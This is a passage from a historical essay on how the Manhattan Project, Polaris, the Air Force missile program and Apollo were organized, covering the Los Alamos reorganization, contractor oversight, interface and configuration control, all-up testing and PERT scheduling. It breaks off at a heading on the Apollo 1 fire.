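It is harder to show that this openness sped up the bomb. Hawkins and colleagues concede that the colloquium was the hardest of the laboratory's meetings to justify on narrow technical grounds, and value it mainly for the sense of common effort it gave. They are also sympathetic to the laboratory, since David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume, had worked in its administration and helped to run its security. Their best evidence for open access concerns the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who first visited in December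 1943. Bohr saw that the physicists, absorbed in small urgent problems, had neglected the study of fission itself, and his questions led to experiments that settled several open points. A visitor who had been shown only one part of the work might not have noticed the neglect.

Concentrating the scientists at Los Alamos had made it easier for them to work together, but the isolation that came with it made it harder to work with the rest of the project. Outside the laboratory they faced the usual restrictions on sharing information. In June 1943 Groves's organization allowed named people at Los Alamos and Chicago to exchange information on chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear properties. They could not discuss the design of the weapon or the reactors, or compare when the laboratory would need bomb material with when the plants could supply it. Los Alamos had to plan its work around the arrival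 of that material, but the estimates it received in the first summer were vague and contradictory, and its governing board complained that scheduling was impossible. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the production plants at Oak Ridge until November.

### The 1944 reorganization

Los Alamos began with four divisions, according to F. G. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*. Hans Bethe ran theoretical physics, Robert Bacher experimental physics, Joseph Kennedy chemistry and metallurgy, and a naval officer, Captain William Parsons, ordnance. All but ordnance could have been university departments. Each division contained smaller groups, and the division heads sat with Oppenheimer on the governing board, which discussed matters ranging from nuclear measurements to the allocation of a single pickup truck.

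In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the project's reactors released too many stray neutrons for a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of fuel into another. The plutonium could only be used in an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the fuel from all sides. Oppenheimer therefore reorganized the laboratory around implosion. OSTI dates his order to July, and Hawkins and colleagues date the reorganization to August.

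He created two new divisions. Weapon Physics, under Bacher, studied how an implosion behaved, and Explosives, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, developed the charges that would produce it. Both took groups from ordnance, and Bacher also brought groups from his old division. What was left of experimental physics became a research division under Wilson, and Enrico Fermi arrived from Chicago to lead another division. People who had been grouped by training were now grouped by the part of the bomb they worked on.

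The theoretical physics division and the chemistry and metallurgy division kept their old form, but they and the research division now treated themselves as services to the implosion program. Bethe's division went furthest, assigning groups of theorists to particular experimental groups to attend their meetings and answer their questions. Parsons kept responsibility for the uranium gun, which was a fairly simple problem by then, and for the design of the final weapon. His engineers had to check with both of the new divisions before simplifying a part to make it easier to manufacture.

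This overlap of duties required more coordination than the old governing board could provide, so Oppenheimer replaced it with separate administrative and technical boards. The technical board was soon overwhelmed too and stopped meeting, though no one formally dissolved it. Smaller committees took over its work. The best known, the Cowpuncher Committee, met from March 1945 to "ride herd" on the implosion program and reported twice a month on experiments, workshop schedules and purchases. That same month, Oppenheimer created separate organizations, equal in standing to divisions, for the test explosion and for delivering the bombs in combat.

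The reorganization was quick because almost everyone involved worked at one site for one director. The chemists and physicists who lost their work on the plutonium gun moved straight into the implosion program. If they had still been scattered among nine institutions, somebody would have had to renegotiate contracts and persuade universities to give up their people. It probably also helped that the laboratory was sixteen months old and its staff were mostly on loan, so few of them had built careers inside the divisions that Oppenheimer broke up.

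*Critical assembly*, a technical history of wartime Los Alamos, describes a new approach to large-scale research there, in which mixed teams of scientists, engineers and soldiers worked toward a fixed mission and relied heavily on trial and error. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) notes that American science and industry widely adopted the laboratory's management practices after the war.

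Even so, Los Alamos could not do all of its own work. In the fall of 1944 Oppenheimer learned that a rocket team at the California Institute of Technology had nearly finished its research and had people, workshops and test ranges to spare. The team took on detonators, fuses, molds for explosives and a standby implosion program. By the following spring both sides agreed that neither understood the other's responsibilities and that they exchanged too little information. They set up a liaison office, a teletype link and eventually regular flights between the sites.

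### Work left in other hands

Los Alamos was small next to the rest of the Manhattan Project. Nearly everyone on the project's payroll at its peak was building or running plants to make bomb material, and industrial companies did most of that work. Du Pont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, while other companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. Research on materials continued at Chicago, Columbia, the University of California and elsewhere. Groves gathered the weapon's designers at Los Alamos but left most of the workers making its fuel with employers who already knew how to manage them.

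For Polaris, the Special Projects Office divided the weapon into subsystems and gave each one to a different organization, rather than setting up a central laboratory like Los Alamos. Lockheed built the missile and Aerojet its motors. The Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the guidance system, which General Electric helped to manufacture, and Westinghouse developed the launcher that pushed the missile out of the submarine. Sperry worked on navigation, the government's weapons laboratory at Livermore in California designed the warhead, and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University evaluated test results. Raborn's office had its own technical branches for the main subsystems, and it took responsibility for making them work together instead of giving that job to a prime contractor.

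Apollo spread its work even more widely. Johnson repeats a claim that it used 20,000 contractors and 200 universities in 80 countries, and Lambright reports that Webb often said 90 to 95 percent of the work was done outside government. Boeing, North American and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V. North American also built the main spacecraft, Grumman built the lunar lander, and MIT designed the guidance system. NASA's policy of contracting out most of its work began under Webb's predecessor, Glennan.

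NASA judged what it was buying through its own centers, chiefly Houston for the spacecraft and von Braun's center at Huntsville for the rockets. Webb feared that the agency knew too little about electronics to deal with companies in that field, so he set up an electronics research center in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

NASA did not always consult the experts it employed. When Huntsville was struggling with unstable combustion in the F-1, the engine used in the Saturn V's first stage, it ignored an offer of help from the Lewis Research Center, NASA's leading organization for propulsion. Shea, then the systems chief in Holmes's Washington office, discovered this at the first of a series of review meetings with the centers, according to *Chariots for Apollo* (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979).

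### Experts on the customer's side

When contractors do most of the work, the government office that hired them depends on what they report. A contractor usually knows more about its product than the office does, and it has an interest in presenting its own design as sound. Without its own engineers, the office cannot easily tell whether a delay is unavoidable or a cheaper solution exists. It also has trouble seeing problems that fall between two companies' work, since neither company is responsible for them.

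Schriever responded by hiring engineers from Ramo-Wooldridge, who worked for him and built no hardware. Their design for a lighter nose cone nearly halved the weight of the missile. Each pound saved at the tip took more than 60 pounds off the whole missile, because a lighter payload needs less fuel, smaller tanks and fewer engines. A company that made only nose cones would have had little reason to look for this saving, because nearly all of the benefit fell on parts that other companies made. Convair had planned for the larger missile, and a redesign would have disrupted its work. Ramo-Wooldridge was responsible for the whole missile and had no stake in any one part.

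The Air Force's ban on the company building hardware protected that position, because the aircraft companies would otherwise have had good reason to hide their designs from a future rival. But the ban dealt with only one conflict of interest, since a company that sells advice can still benefit from making its advice seem indispensable.

#### General Electric

Webb and Holmes tried something similar for Apollo, under less favorable conditions. Schriever had few engineers of his own in 1954, so Ramo-Wooldridge filled a gap. NASA's centers already had many engineers who saw judging contractors as their job.

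Soon after Holmes arrived, NASA hired General Electric to work on reliability, ground equipment for testing the vehicles before launch, and integration, which meant analyzing how the spacecraft and rocket would work as one vehicle. The centers wanted help with the first two tasks but resisted having a contractor tell government engineers how to put their vehicles together. Edward Miller of General Electric recalled that people in Houston "considered us Headquarters spies".

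General Electric began monthly review meetings in February 1962 and by August was complaining that NASA's people did not understand its role. Boeing and Chrysler, the two main builders of the Saturn rockets, objected to unannounced visits and could not see how General Electric would help them. NASA promised to arrange every visit in advance. Houston's Apollo manager warned General Electric, in capital letters, to do nothing without a work order that his office had approved. The contract was meant to give Washington its own view of the centers and their contractors, so this rule removed much of the contract's value.

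General Electric ended up with almost a thousand people on the job. More than half of them worked at Daytona Beach in Florida, near the launch site, designing and assembling the equipment that tested spacecraft before flight. The centers accepted this work, and Huntsville asked for more of it. General Electric's integration role stayed small. The threat of a larger role may have helped, since *Chariots for Apollo* lists keeping General Electric out among the reasons that the centers began to cooperate more closely. After the 1967 fire, when the centers were in a much weaker position to object, Webb gave Boeing a job much like the one they had refused to let General Electric do.

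#### Bellcomm

Webb also asked the president of the telephone company AT&T to form a small group of systems engineers to work alongside Holmes's staff in Washington. The group, called Bellcomm, started work in March 1962 and never had more than 200 people. Its first tasks were to study possible routes to the Moon and then help defend NASA's choice of lunar orbit rendezvous.

Shea next wanted Bellcomm to work out reference trajectories, which are detailed analyses of a complete flight to the Moon and back. John Mayer spoke for Houston's mission planners at a meeting in Texas. He told Shea that the planners had been doing this for two years and that headquarters was intruding on the centers' work again. Shea replied that Bellcomm would support the planners without second-guessing them.

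Houston complained partly because Bellcomm's engineers sometimes gave headquarters outdated information, which center staff then had to spend time correcting. The engineers were not always present and could not keep up with the latest data and flight rules. Still, Bellcomm produced useful evaluations of almost every aspect of Apollo, and its engineers were among the first to push for precise landings on the Moon, which later missions achieved. A small staff could raise questions that the centers were too busy to ask, even if it couldn't match their knowledge of daily operations.

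NASA also got expertise by hiring from the Air Force's missile program. In 1963 Webb offered Holmes's job to the president of Space Technology Laboratories, the company that had grown out of Ramo-Wooldridge's missile work. He declined and recommended his vice president, George Mueller. Mueller brought in Phillips, who came with about 20 Air Force officers to fill key positions. They had the authority of NASA's own chain of command, which General Electric and Bellcomm lacked. That authority probably mattered more than engineering skill. Before the 1967 fire, a support contractor knew enough to warn Houston of the danger but could not make anyone there act.

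### What each program concentrated

Only the Manhattan Project gathered its leading experts in one place, and it did so only to design the weapon. Those experts made the technical judgments about the weapon at Los Alamos, while Groves made decisions about the project as a whole. Polaris left its experts where they were, and Raborn's office decided how their work fitted together. Schriever's program relied on one company for technical advice, but Air Force officers made the decisions. In Apollo, Webb and a few colleagues made the largest decisions, but most of the technical judgment stayed with the centers, which were strong enough to resist Washington's attempts to build up a rival source of judgment.

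Whether a program gathered its people in one place or divided the work seems to have depended on the kind of work. The scientists at Los Alamos were still discovering what the problems were, so nobody could have written a subcontract for each one. The Polaris and Apollo offices could specify much more in advance, so they could divide the work and concentrate on checking it. Secrecy complicates the comparison, because the Army wanted an isolated site for the bomb designers anyway. But the scientists had found the scattered arrangement of 1942 unworkable for technical reasons, and would have had a strong case for a single laboratory even without the need for secrecy.

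## Systems engineering and schedule control

When many companies each build one piece of a rocket, someone has to make the pieces fit and get them all to the launch site on time. Systems engineers did the first job, and program offices tried to do the second with charts, meetings and scheduling methods. Some of these tools solved real problems, while others improved a program's reputation more than they helped build its rocket.

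### Why interfaces fail

An interface is a boundary where two parts, or the two organizations that make them, must fit together. It can be a ring of bolts, an electrical plug, the order in which two machines act, or a control panel that a person reads. Johnson traces many technical failures to interfaces and writes that simple mistakes are as likely as complex ones. For instance, when German and Italian engineers first joined their sections of the Europa rocket, the connecting rings had different diameters.

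Timing errors cause subtler failures. When a rocket drops an empty stage, the explosive charges that release it have to fire at the right time relative to the engines' valves and pumps. Some designers drew electrical power from the engine pumps, so if the timing was off, the equipment controlling the sequence could lose power, and the stages could collide or fail to separate.

Ranger 6, an unmanned NASA Moon probe, shows that a fault in one part of a system can disable a distant part. Propellant ignited outside the rocket's first stage and shorted some badly protected pins on a connector between the rocket and the ground equipment. The pins were on circuits that ran up to the spacecraft, which failed three days later as it neared the Moon. Engineers who tested only the spacecraft would have had little reason to inspect a connector on the first stage.

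People on either side of an interface also misunderstand each other. Each company checks its own part against its own drawings, so if two companies understand their shared interface differently, both parts can pass inspection and still not fit together. Johnson credits some farsighted managers with seeing that an interface connects people and organizations as well as hardware.

### How many links there are

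The number of possible misunderstandings grows faster than the number of organizations. Among n organizations there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so seven organizations have 21 links between them and twenty have 190. If a central integrator deals with each organization separately, there are only seven links in the first case and twenty in the second.

This arithmetic overstates the problem in one way, because most pairs of companies do not make parts that touch. The first stage, for example, meets the second stage but not the spacecraft. But weight, vibration and radio interference affect the whole vehicle. *The Saturn Management Concept* (Bilstein, 1974) gives an example from the Saturn V. The Apollo spacecraft grew heavier during development, so NASA ordered North American to take weight out of the S-II, the rocket's second stage, even though other companies' parts sat between the two. The changes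 made the S-II harder to manufacture.

The arithmetic also leaves out the integrator's difficulties. It has to know enough about all seven organizations' work to notice a conflict and have the authority to settle it. It can become a bottleneck if every question has to pass through it. Apollo avoided this by letting the people on each side of an interface settle most questions directly and send only their disagreements to the center.

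### Documents, panels and working groups

By the early 1960s systems engineers were recording each boundary in an interface control document, a set of drawings and written instructions that defined the boundary and who was responsible for each side. A contractor could therefore look up which other contractors a change would affect before proposing it. Nobody could alter the document until all the parties agreed.

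NASA had two levels of these documents for the Saturn program. Level A covered interfaces between NASA's centers, such as the one between Huntsville's rocket and Houston's spacecraft. Level B covered interfaces between items from different contractors. The level determined who had to approve a change. A company took changes inside its own stage to that stage's change board, while changes that affected another contractor's item went to the program office.

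When a change affected another center, it went to an Inter-Center Coordination Panel, made up of technical staff from the centers involved. If the panel could not agree, a Panel Review Board chaired by the head of the Apollo program in Washington made the final decision.

Huntsville also had working groups, which Oswald Lange, then head of its Saturn office, set up in 1960. A senior engineer from one of the center's laboratories led each group, and the members included people from the program offices. The groups monitored particular problems between stages and recommended solutions, but the program office still made the final decisions. Lange wanted a fast way to use the knowledge of Huntsville's staff and the contractors without taking responsibility away from either.

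Mueller considered this system the most important contribution of systems engineering to Apollo. In a 1989 discussion printed in NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), he said that because of strict interface control, parts delivered to the launch site "almost always" fitted together. He had a stake in the claim, since he had tried to sell von Braun's center on systems engineering before he joined NASA. But the claim is easy to check, because everybody at the launch site would have known if the parts had not fitted.

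### Keeping interfaces small

Documents and panels help people manage an interface, but designers can also make the interface simpler. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, Low calls minimizing the connections between complicated pieces of hardware an important design rule that NASA had not discussed as often as it should. With fewer connections, the two organizations responsible for the hardware can work fairly independently.

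His example is the boundary between the Saturn rocket and the Apollo spacecraft. Only about 100 wires crossed it, including duplicates in case a circuit failed, and most were for the system that detected emergencies. Designers also required each module to supply the electrical power for the actions it carried out. In an emergency, relays closing in the rocket could fire the motor that pulled the crew to safety, but the power came from the spacecraft's batteries.

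As a result, Low writes, one man could fully understand the interface and cope with the effects of a change on either side. He guesses that ten times as many wires would have needed a hundred, or perhaps a thousand, times as many people. He gives no calculation, but the lower figure is plausible. A hundred wires form 4,950 pairs that might affect each other, and a thousand wires form 499,500, about a hundred times as many.

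Huntsville applied a similar idea to its dealings with companies. Douglas built the S-IVB stage for two rockets, the Saturn IB and the Saturn V, each with its own program office. Huntsville made the Saturn IB office's manager for the stage a deputy to his Saturn V counterpart, so that Douglas dealt with one customer instead of two.

### Concurrency

Concurrency makes all of this harder, because people on both sides of an interface have to work before either design is finished. The older practice of correcting a prototype before ordering production avoided this problem.

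If research, design and production each take two years, they take six years in sequence. If each starts one year after the previous one, they take four, but the designers spend a year working from unfinished research, and the factory tools up for an unfinished design. Any mistake found during these overlaps means redoing work in two or three places. Trevor Gardner, Schriever's ally in the Air Force, described this tradeoff as having to "buy time with money".

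Overlapping work was in use before Schriever had a word for it. During the Second World War, factories delivered aircraft to combat units and test units at the same time. The combat units found the faults, and the Army had to ground the aircraft for modification. In 1951 Schriever's study group proposed, as a compromise, that the factory start early but work slowly until testers had found and corrected the faults.

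Concurrency sped up the missile program. Schriever's office opened in August 1954, and the Atlas missile was in flight tests by 1957. How much of this speed came from overlapping the work is uncertain, because the program also had top national priority and plenty of money. The test failures also had several causes, including new technology and haste. In 1962 Benjamin Bellis, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, concluded that concurrency "requires MORE formality, not LESS". When stages of work overlap, several groups may build on a mistake before anyone notices it, whereas in sequential work it can still be found before the next stage begins.

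Concurrency created extra work in Apollo too. NASA hired North American to build the main spacecraft in 1961, before it had decided how to reach the Moon. Owen Morris, the chief engineer of the lunar lander, said in the workshop proceedings NASA published that the agency knew enough to start, because any plan would need a craft to carry the crew there and back. But the plan NASA chose in 1962 required the spacecraft to dock with a separate lander. The first version of the spacecraft, Block I, had no docking equipment and no way for the crew to move between the two craft. NASA sent North American guidelines for a second version, Block II, in early 1964 (Morse and Bays 1973, *The Apollo Spacecraft*). Waiting for the decision would have avoided the need for a second version but delayed the work common to both.

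Overlap also made it hard to learn from earlier spacecraft. Christopher Kraft, who directed flight operations in Houston, said Apollo's engineers were working so hard that they struggled to apply the lessons of the Mercury and Gemini programs to its design. He thought the pause after the 1967 fire gave them the chance to do so, and that this was part of the reason they finished in the 1960s.

### The Apollo program office

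By 1963 NASA had the parts of a management system but no reliable way to connect them. At Huntsville, von Braun and his laboratory chiefs reached most technical decisions by consensus, as they had for years in Germany and in the Army. The Saturn program office had only 154 people in the spring of 1963, while each of nine technical divisions had several hundred. Consensus worked for the early Saturn rockets because Huntsville built their lower stages itself. But the Saturn V was too big for Huntsville to build, and companies across the country would make its stages.

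When George Mueller took over human spaceflight that year, he thought the centers were too independent and did not communicate with Washington regularly enough. In September, the reorganization divided Huntsville into two halves of equal rank, one for the laboratories and one for the program offices, which managed the companies. Mueller told von Braun that the laboratories would have to accept more of a supporting role.

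#### The five boxes

Mueller then put the same five offices under the program manager at each center and in his own headquarters. NASA staff called them "GEM boxes", after his initials:

| Office | What it did |
|---|---|
| Program control | Costs, schedules, contracts and records of the design |
| Systems engineering | The mission and the specifications for the whole vehicle |
| Test | Plans and standards for tests |
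| Reliability and quality | Standards, failure reports and statistics |
| Flight operations | Making sure that hardware was ready to fly with a crew |

Formal orders still went from Mueller to a center's director and then to the program manager. But day to day, a test engineer at Huntsville could call the test office in Washington and talk to someone who did the same work. Morris recalled that you could call your counterpart in another organization without ever having met him. Most of the contractors set up similar offices.

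The arrangement also forced people to think early about questions such as testing. Mueller wanted somebody responsible for testing while the design was still on paper, so that engineers would design parts they could test. He recalled that the centers reacted to his ideas with "downright disbelief", and that it took a long time to convince them that a program office should run alongside their existing departments.

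It probably helped that the boxes belonged to the centers. Houston's engineers had seen General Electric's people as spies from headquarters, but the staff in the boxes worked for the center's own program manager. The system connected the centers with Mueller's office but went no higher, so it provided no way to bypass Mueller when General Phillips's criticisms of North American failed to reach Webb.

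#### Phillips and Rudolph

Phillips arrived in December 1963 as deputy director of the Apollo program and soon became its director. He chaired the board that settled disputes between centers and oversaw contractors' performance. Arthur Rudolph ran the Saturn V program office at Huntsville. He had managed missile projects for the Army and then worked in systems engineering at headquarters.

Rudolph said the biggest problem in a large program was getting everyone "to sing from the same sheet of music". He made each of his offices write a plan of what it would do and how. His staff often resented the work, but Bilstein reports that most changed their minds because writing the plans had made them think through how their work affected other offices, even though they seldom looked at the plans again.

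Rudolph also wanted a person's name on every chart. Staff kept notebooks listing who was responsible for each part of the rocket at Huntsville, at the other centers and at the contractors. If a valve failed, the program office could call the people responsible for it directly instead of asking an office manager who might know about it. The charts hung in a Program Control Center, a conference room where Rudolph reviewed the program. Headquarters, the other centers and the main contractors had similar rooms that displayed the same kind of information.

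Rudolph left his project managers free to act as long as they met their targets for performance, schedule and budget. This kept his workload manageable but depended on the managers telling him when something was wrong. The S-II project manager claimed adequate progress while the program control office saw signs of danger. In September 1965 an S-II stage broke apart in a loading test at North American's plant. In May 1966 another exploded in a pressure test and injured several technicians.

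Huntsville then sent teams of specialists to the factory and the test site, and Rudolph spent heavily on overtime, staff and research for the project. The stage eventually flew well, but the office had had both a warning and a reassurance, and could not tell from its charts which to believe.

#### Control over contractors

Huntsville also kept a resident manager with a small staff in each of the main contractors' plants, with power to make some decisions on the spot. Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, admitted that companies were sensitive about this supervision but said looser control had not worked well. NASA could also intervene in how a company was organized. Lee James, a Huntsville manager, reported in 1964 that it had forced Douglas to make its Sacramento test site a separate unit because nobody there had been in a position to coordinate the work.

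Mueller dealt with the heads of the companies through an Apollo Executives Group, which first met in the fall of 1963. It brought together the presidents of contractors such as Boeing, North American and Grumman and the directors of NASA's centers. They visited one another's plants and heard about one another's problems. Mueller believed that Apollo could not have succeeded without the group. He said in 1989 that conflict-of-interest rules would by then have made it impossible to set up.

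This supervision produced an enormous amount of paperwork. The Saturn V office once needed several weeks to establish which instructions took precedence over others, and it made another chart to resolve the problem.

### All-up testing

Mueller's riskiest decision that fall was about flight tests. Engineers had usually tested a large rocket by flying a working first stage with dummy stages and a dummy spacecraft on top, then adding working parts on later flights. The Saturn I flew this way four times before it carried a working upper stage on its fifth flight, in January 1964.

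Under all-up testing, every part was to be live from the first flight, in a form as close as possible to the one that would go to the Moon. The Saturn V had three stages and a spacecraft. If engineers had added one working part per flight, the complete vehicle would not have flown until the fourth flight, and a crew could have flown on the sixth, after two successful rehearsals. With everything live from the start, a crew could fly on the third, also after two rehearsals.

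NASA planned that, and the third Saturn V carried a crew on Apollo 8 in December 1968. One flight could also serve several purposes. The first Saturn V flight, Apollo 4, tested both the rocket and the spacecraft's heat shield, which reentered the atmosphere under conditions like those of a return from the Moon. NASA also canceled four crewed Saturn I flights, though Morse and Bays attribute that to the rocket being an interim design that would not go to the Moon.

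#### The risk

All-up testing risked losing a whole vehicle at once. At the 1989 workshop, Maxime Faget, Houston's head of engineering, said the worse danger was that engineers might not be able to work out which part had caused a big failure when everything was running. Mueller agreed that this was "the real risk". Engineers in a step-by-step program can suspect the newest part first, but nearly every part is new in an all-up test.

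Ground testing reduced the danger by catching faults before flight. To find faults in workmanship, Apollo's engineers shook and heated components that were otherwise ready for installation. Low reports that 5 percent failed the vibration tests and 10.3 percent failed the thermal tests. He writes that if those faults had appeared in flight, NASA would very likely still have been waiting for its first landing. The S-II explosions also happened on the ground, where engineers could examine the wreckage.

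The first Saturn V test flight, Apollo 4, went almost perfectly in 1967. NASA still flew a second test, Apollo 6, which exposed serious defects in the rocket's propulsion and in the structure that joined it to the spacecraft. An igniter line failed on one of the second-stage engines, and crossed wiring then caused a second engine to shut down. Crossed wiring like this can go unnoticed until an engine has to be shut down, so a single successful flight is weak evidence that a rocket is sound.

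The original plan called for two successful uncrewed flights before anyone flew. Apollo 6 was not a clean success, but NASA put three men on the next Saturn V. Engineers had found the causes of its problems and changed the hardware after extensive ground tests, and Kraft remembered no opposition among the managers by the time of launch. NASA avoided another uncrewed flight partly because the managers accepted repairs that had been tested only on the ground. If Apollo 6 had failed in a way that nobody could explain, they would have had to fly at least one more test.

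Faget, who thought all-up testing a good idea even at the time, warned that in hindsight "anything that works is bound to be a good idea". Apollo is one case, and it never had the kind of failure he feared, one whose cause could not be traced. NASA was also more cautious with crews than with rockets. After Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit, managers considered landing on the next flight, but they decided that too much was still unknown and sent Apollo 10 to rehearse in lunar orbit first.

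### PERT

In a program this large, a delay in one task may postpone the whole program or make no difference. The Navy developed PERT for Polaris to tell these cases apart. Planners draw a network of every task, showing which tasks must finish before others can begin. They then ask for three estimates of how long each task will take: an optimistic time (a), a most likely time (m) and a pessimistic time (b).

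The expected time for a task is a weighted average:

(a + 4m + b) / 6

The variance, which measures how uncertain the time is, treats the gap between the best and worst cases as six standard deviations:

((b − a) / 6)²

Suppose engineers have to develop a missile's motor and its guidance system, and can work on both at once. When both are ready, the engineers join and test them, a step called integration. The estimates are in months.

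| Task | a | m | b | Expected time | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 4 | 6 | 14 | 7 | 2.78 |
| Guidance | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0.11 |
| Integration | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.11 |

For the motor, the expected time is (4 + 24 + 14) / 6 = 7 months. The path through the motor and integration therefore takes 10 months, and the path through guidance takes 9. The longer path is called the critical path because any delay on it delays the whole program. Guidance can slip by a month without delaying the expected finish.

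The variances along the critical path add up to 2.89, and the square root of that sum gives a standard deviation of 1.7 months. To estimate the chance of finishing within 12 months, PERT treats the total duration as a bell curve centered on 10 months. Twelve months is 2 / 1.7, or about 1.2, standard deviations above the center, which gives a chance of about 88 percent.

The motor and guidance both have a most likely time of 6 months, so a plan with single estimates would show two equal paths of 9 months. PERT's three estimates show that the motor is more likely than guidance to cause a delay, and that the chance of finishing within 9 months is only about 28 percent. A manager with spare money would know to spend it on the motor.

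#### What the method leaves out

PERT covers only the tasks on the list. Suppose engineers discover after integration that they need an unplanned two-month test. The expected finish moves from 10 months to 12, and the chance of finishing within 12 falls from 88 percent to 50. For a new kind of weapon or spacecraft, the missing tasks may be the ones that matter most. The S-II schedules probably included no time for replacing a stage that had burst.

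PERT also calculates the odds from only one path. This matters little in the example, since guidance is almost certain to be ready in time for a 12-month finish. If guidance were as uncertain as the motor, with the same estimates of 4, 6 and 14 months, PERT would still give 88 percent, because each path on its own has that chance. But integration cannot start until both parts are ready, and the chance that both paths finish in time would be about 78 percent. With ten such parts it would be about 30 percent. The standard calculation therefore overstates the chance of finishing on time whenever several paths are nearly as long as the critical one, which is common in a large program.

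Adding the variances also assumes that delays are independent, but a shortage of skilled welders would delay many tasks together and make the true spread wider. Finally, the estimates come from people who may want to keep their project or avoid blame, and the formula doesn't correct for that.

#### The dispute over Polaris

Sapolsky concluded in his study of Polaris that PERT had nothing directly to do with the program's technical success, though the method became famous along with the missile and many people assumed it explained that success. PERT's reputation was extremely valuable to Raborn's office, which encouraged it. The office's technical managers resisted PERT until they realized that Raborn wanted them to appear to use it, whether or not they relied on it in their work.

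Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, reviews Sapolsky's book and agrees that PERT never played the role in Polaris that people generally claim. He criticizes project management researchers for largely ignoring this finding. He also suggests that planning techniques have uses besides accurate scheduling, such as giving different groups a common object to coordinate around, winning legitimacy and trust, and helping people picture an uncertain future as predictable.

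Some of the most specific testimony in favor of PERT comes from the Saturn V program. Technicians at plants around the country reported progress on their parts, and staff transferred the reports to computer cards and tapes. The network covered 90,000 events, which a chart in Rudolph's control room summarized in about 800 entries. If a part failed a test in California, managers could see how that might affect a later test in Mississippi or a launch in Florida. Von Braun said in 1964 that PERT was the best available source of information on the state of the hardware, and in 1973 managers at Huntsville still called it one of their most useful systems.

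Bilstein, who records this praise, also gives reasons to discount it. The network did not reveal a problem with parts on a test version of the first stage. It was very expensive and took many people at NASA and the contractors to run. Huntsville abandoned it around the time of the first Saturn V launch in 1967, so it was not used for scheduling in the last year and a half before the Moon landing. Richard Smith, who later held Rudolph's job, thought PERT had some use for preliminary planning. But he said that with tens of thousands of events per stage, it was hard to analyze and usually out of date, and people could manipulate it to hide problems.

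The Saturn evidence is consistent with Sapolsky's account, since it concerns a different program at a time when PERT was already famous. It suggests that PERT had some practical value for planning, even if it was a poor way to control work already under way. However, von Braun was speaking to a committee that advised NASA on management, which he had reason to impress. There is much less evidence that PERT helped to build Polaris than its fame would suggest. Sapolsky took the method's rapid spread to other organizations as a sign of how unsure managers were about running large projects, and therefore how quick they were to adopt a technique with an impressive reputation.

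## Configuration control

PERT could show managers that a part would reach the launch site late, but not that it would differ from its drawings. A manufacturer might have moved a connector to fix a fault, or thickened a bracket and added weight, without telling the companies that made the adjoining parts. To prevent this, under configuration control nobody may change the baseline, the approved description of a design, until engineers have assessed the effects and a named authority has agreed. Johnson writes that configuration management, which covers both this rule and the records behind it, "formed the heart of Apollo's system".

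### Origins in the missile program

The older, sequential way of developing aircraft made such a rule largely unnecessary. Johnson notes that a company released its production drawings only after the Army had approved a second test model, so the drawings described an aircraft that had already passed its tests.

Concurrency removed that safeguard. Factories were building missiles while test engineers were still finding faults in them, so two missiles from the same production line could differ. The drawings and the hardware could also stop matching when one was changed before the other. Schriever's office had accepted much of this for the sake of speed.

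The missiles often failed, some types more than half the time. After a failure, engineers had the radio signals from the flight but no missile to take apart, so they had to reason from the drawings. If the missile had not matched its drawings, they could blame the wrong part or correct a design that differed from the one that flew.

Engineers responded with formal control of changes and stricter inspection and testing. Managers then insisted that each proposed change come with its cost and effect on the schedule as well as the technical data. Through this procedure, engineers learned whether a change would break something elsewhere, and managers learned its cost before anyone started work.

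Mueller and Phillips brought the method to Apollo. They applied it so strictly that even von Braun asked for "a little more flexibility", as Eve Lichtgarn notes in her review of Johnson's book.

### The procedure

1. The program office freezes a baseline. It approves a set of drawings, specifications and interface documents as the official description of the design on a given date.
2. Someone proposes a change, in writing, with the reason for it and a list of the parts and drawings it affects.
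3. Engineers assess it. Those responsible for neighboring parts, for tests, for computer programs and for crew procedures work out what it would do to them, and the contractor estimates the cost, the weight and the delay.
4. A named person decides. Minor changes go to a panel and larger ones to a change board. Houston's rules reserved for its board, among others, any change that altered a spacecraft's weight, moved a delivery date or raised a contract's cost by more than $300,000.
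5. The office records the decision. An approved change produces an engineering order, which tells the factory or the launch site what to alter on which vehicle, and the corrected drawings become part of the new baseline.
6. Inspectors check that the hardware matches, and list every order that nobody has yet carried out.

Managers can easily neglect the last step, checking that the work was done, because a signed order looks like a finished job. For each Apollo spacecraft, North American kept a computer listing of engineering orders that showed which ones workers had completed. Technicians also had to record every part they removed and every temporary part they installed. Each record stayed open until an inspector confirmed that the part was back in the condition required for launch. On missile programs, Johnson writes, the military gave quality inspectors their own reporting channels so that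 neither contractors nor officials could press them to pass bad work.

### The Phillips review

North American had agreed to rules of this kind for the main spacecraft and the S-II stage, but by late 1965 it was not following them. Mueller asked Phillips to find out why both projects were late and over budget. Phillips's team began a two-week review on 22 November and presented its findings to the company on 19 December.

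The *Phillips Report* (1965) dealt mostly with schedules, costs and management. The first spacecraft meant to carry a crew was more than a year behind schedule, and the estimated cost of ten S-II stages had more than tripled. Phillips thought the company had too many people on the work. He also doubted that its program managers could be accountable for results when each directly controlled less than half of the labor on his program.

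The findings on configuration partly explained the delays. The company's engineers did not follow the agreed procedures, and they issued drawings and orders that were "late, incomplete, and incorrect". The factory had to build from information that kept changing, and it shipped hardware with thousands of hours of work still to do. Phillips told the company to finish its hardware before shipping it and to set up an accurate way to certify the configuration of what it delivered.

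Mueller's accompanying letter gave the example of an S-II test stage that had left the factory with about 21,000 hours of work outstanding, partly because of engineering orders still to be carried out and partly because of missing parts. The figure had since passed 50,000. NASA could not fire the stage until the work was finished, so it could not find the faults that would lead to further changes to the flight stages.

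Phillips asked for a reply by the end of January 1966 and recommended that his team return in March. North American later delivered a spacecraft with many orders not yet carried out, and by the end of January 1967 it was on a launch pad in Florida.

### The Apollo 1 fire

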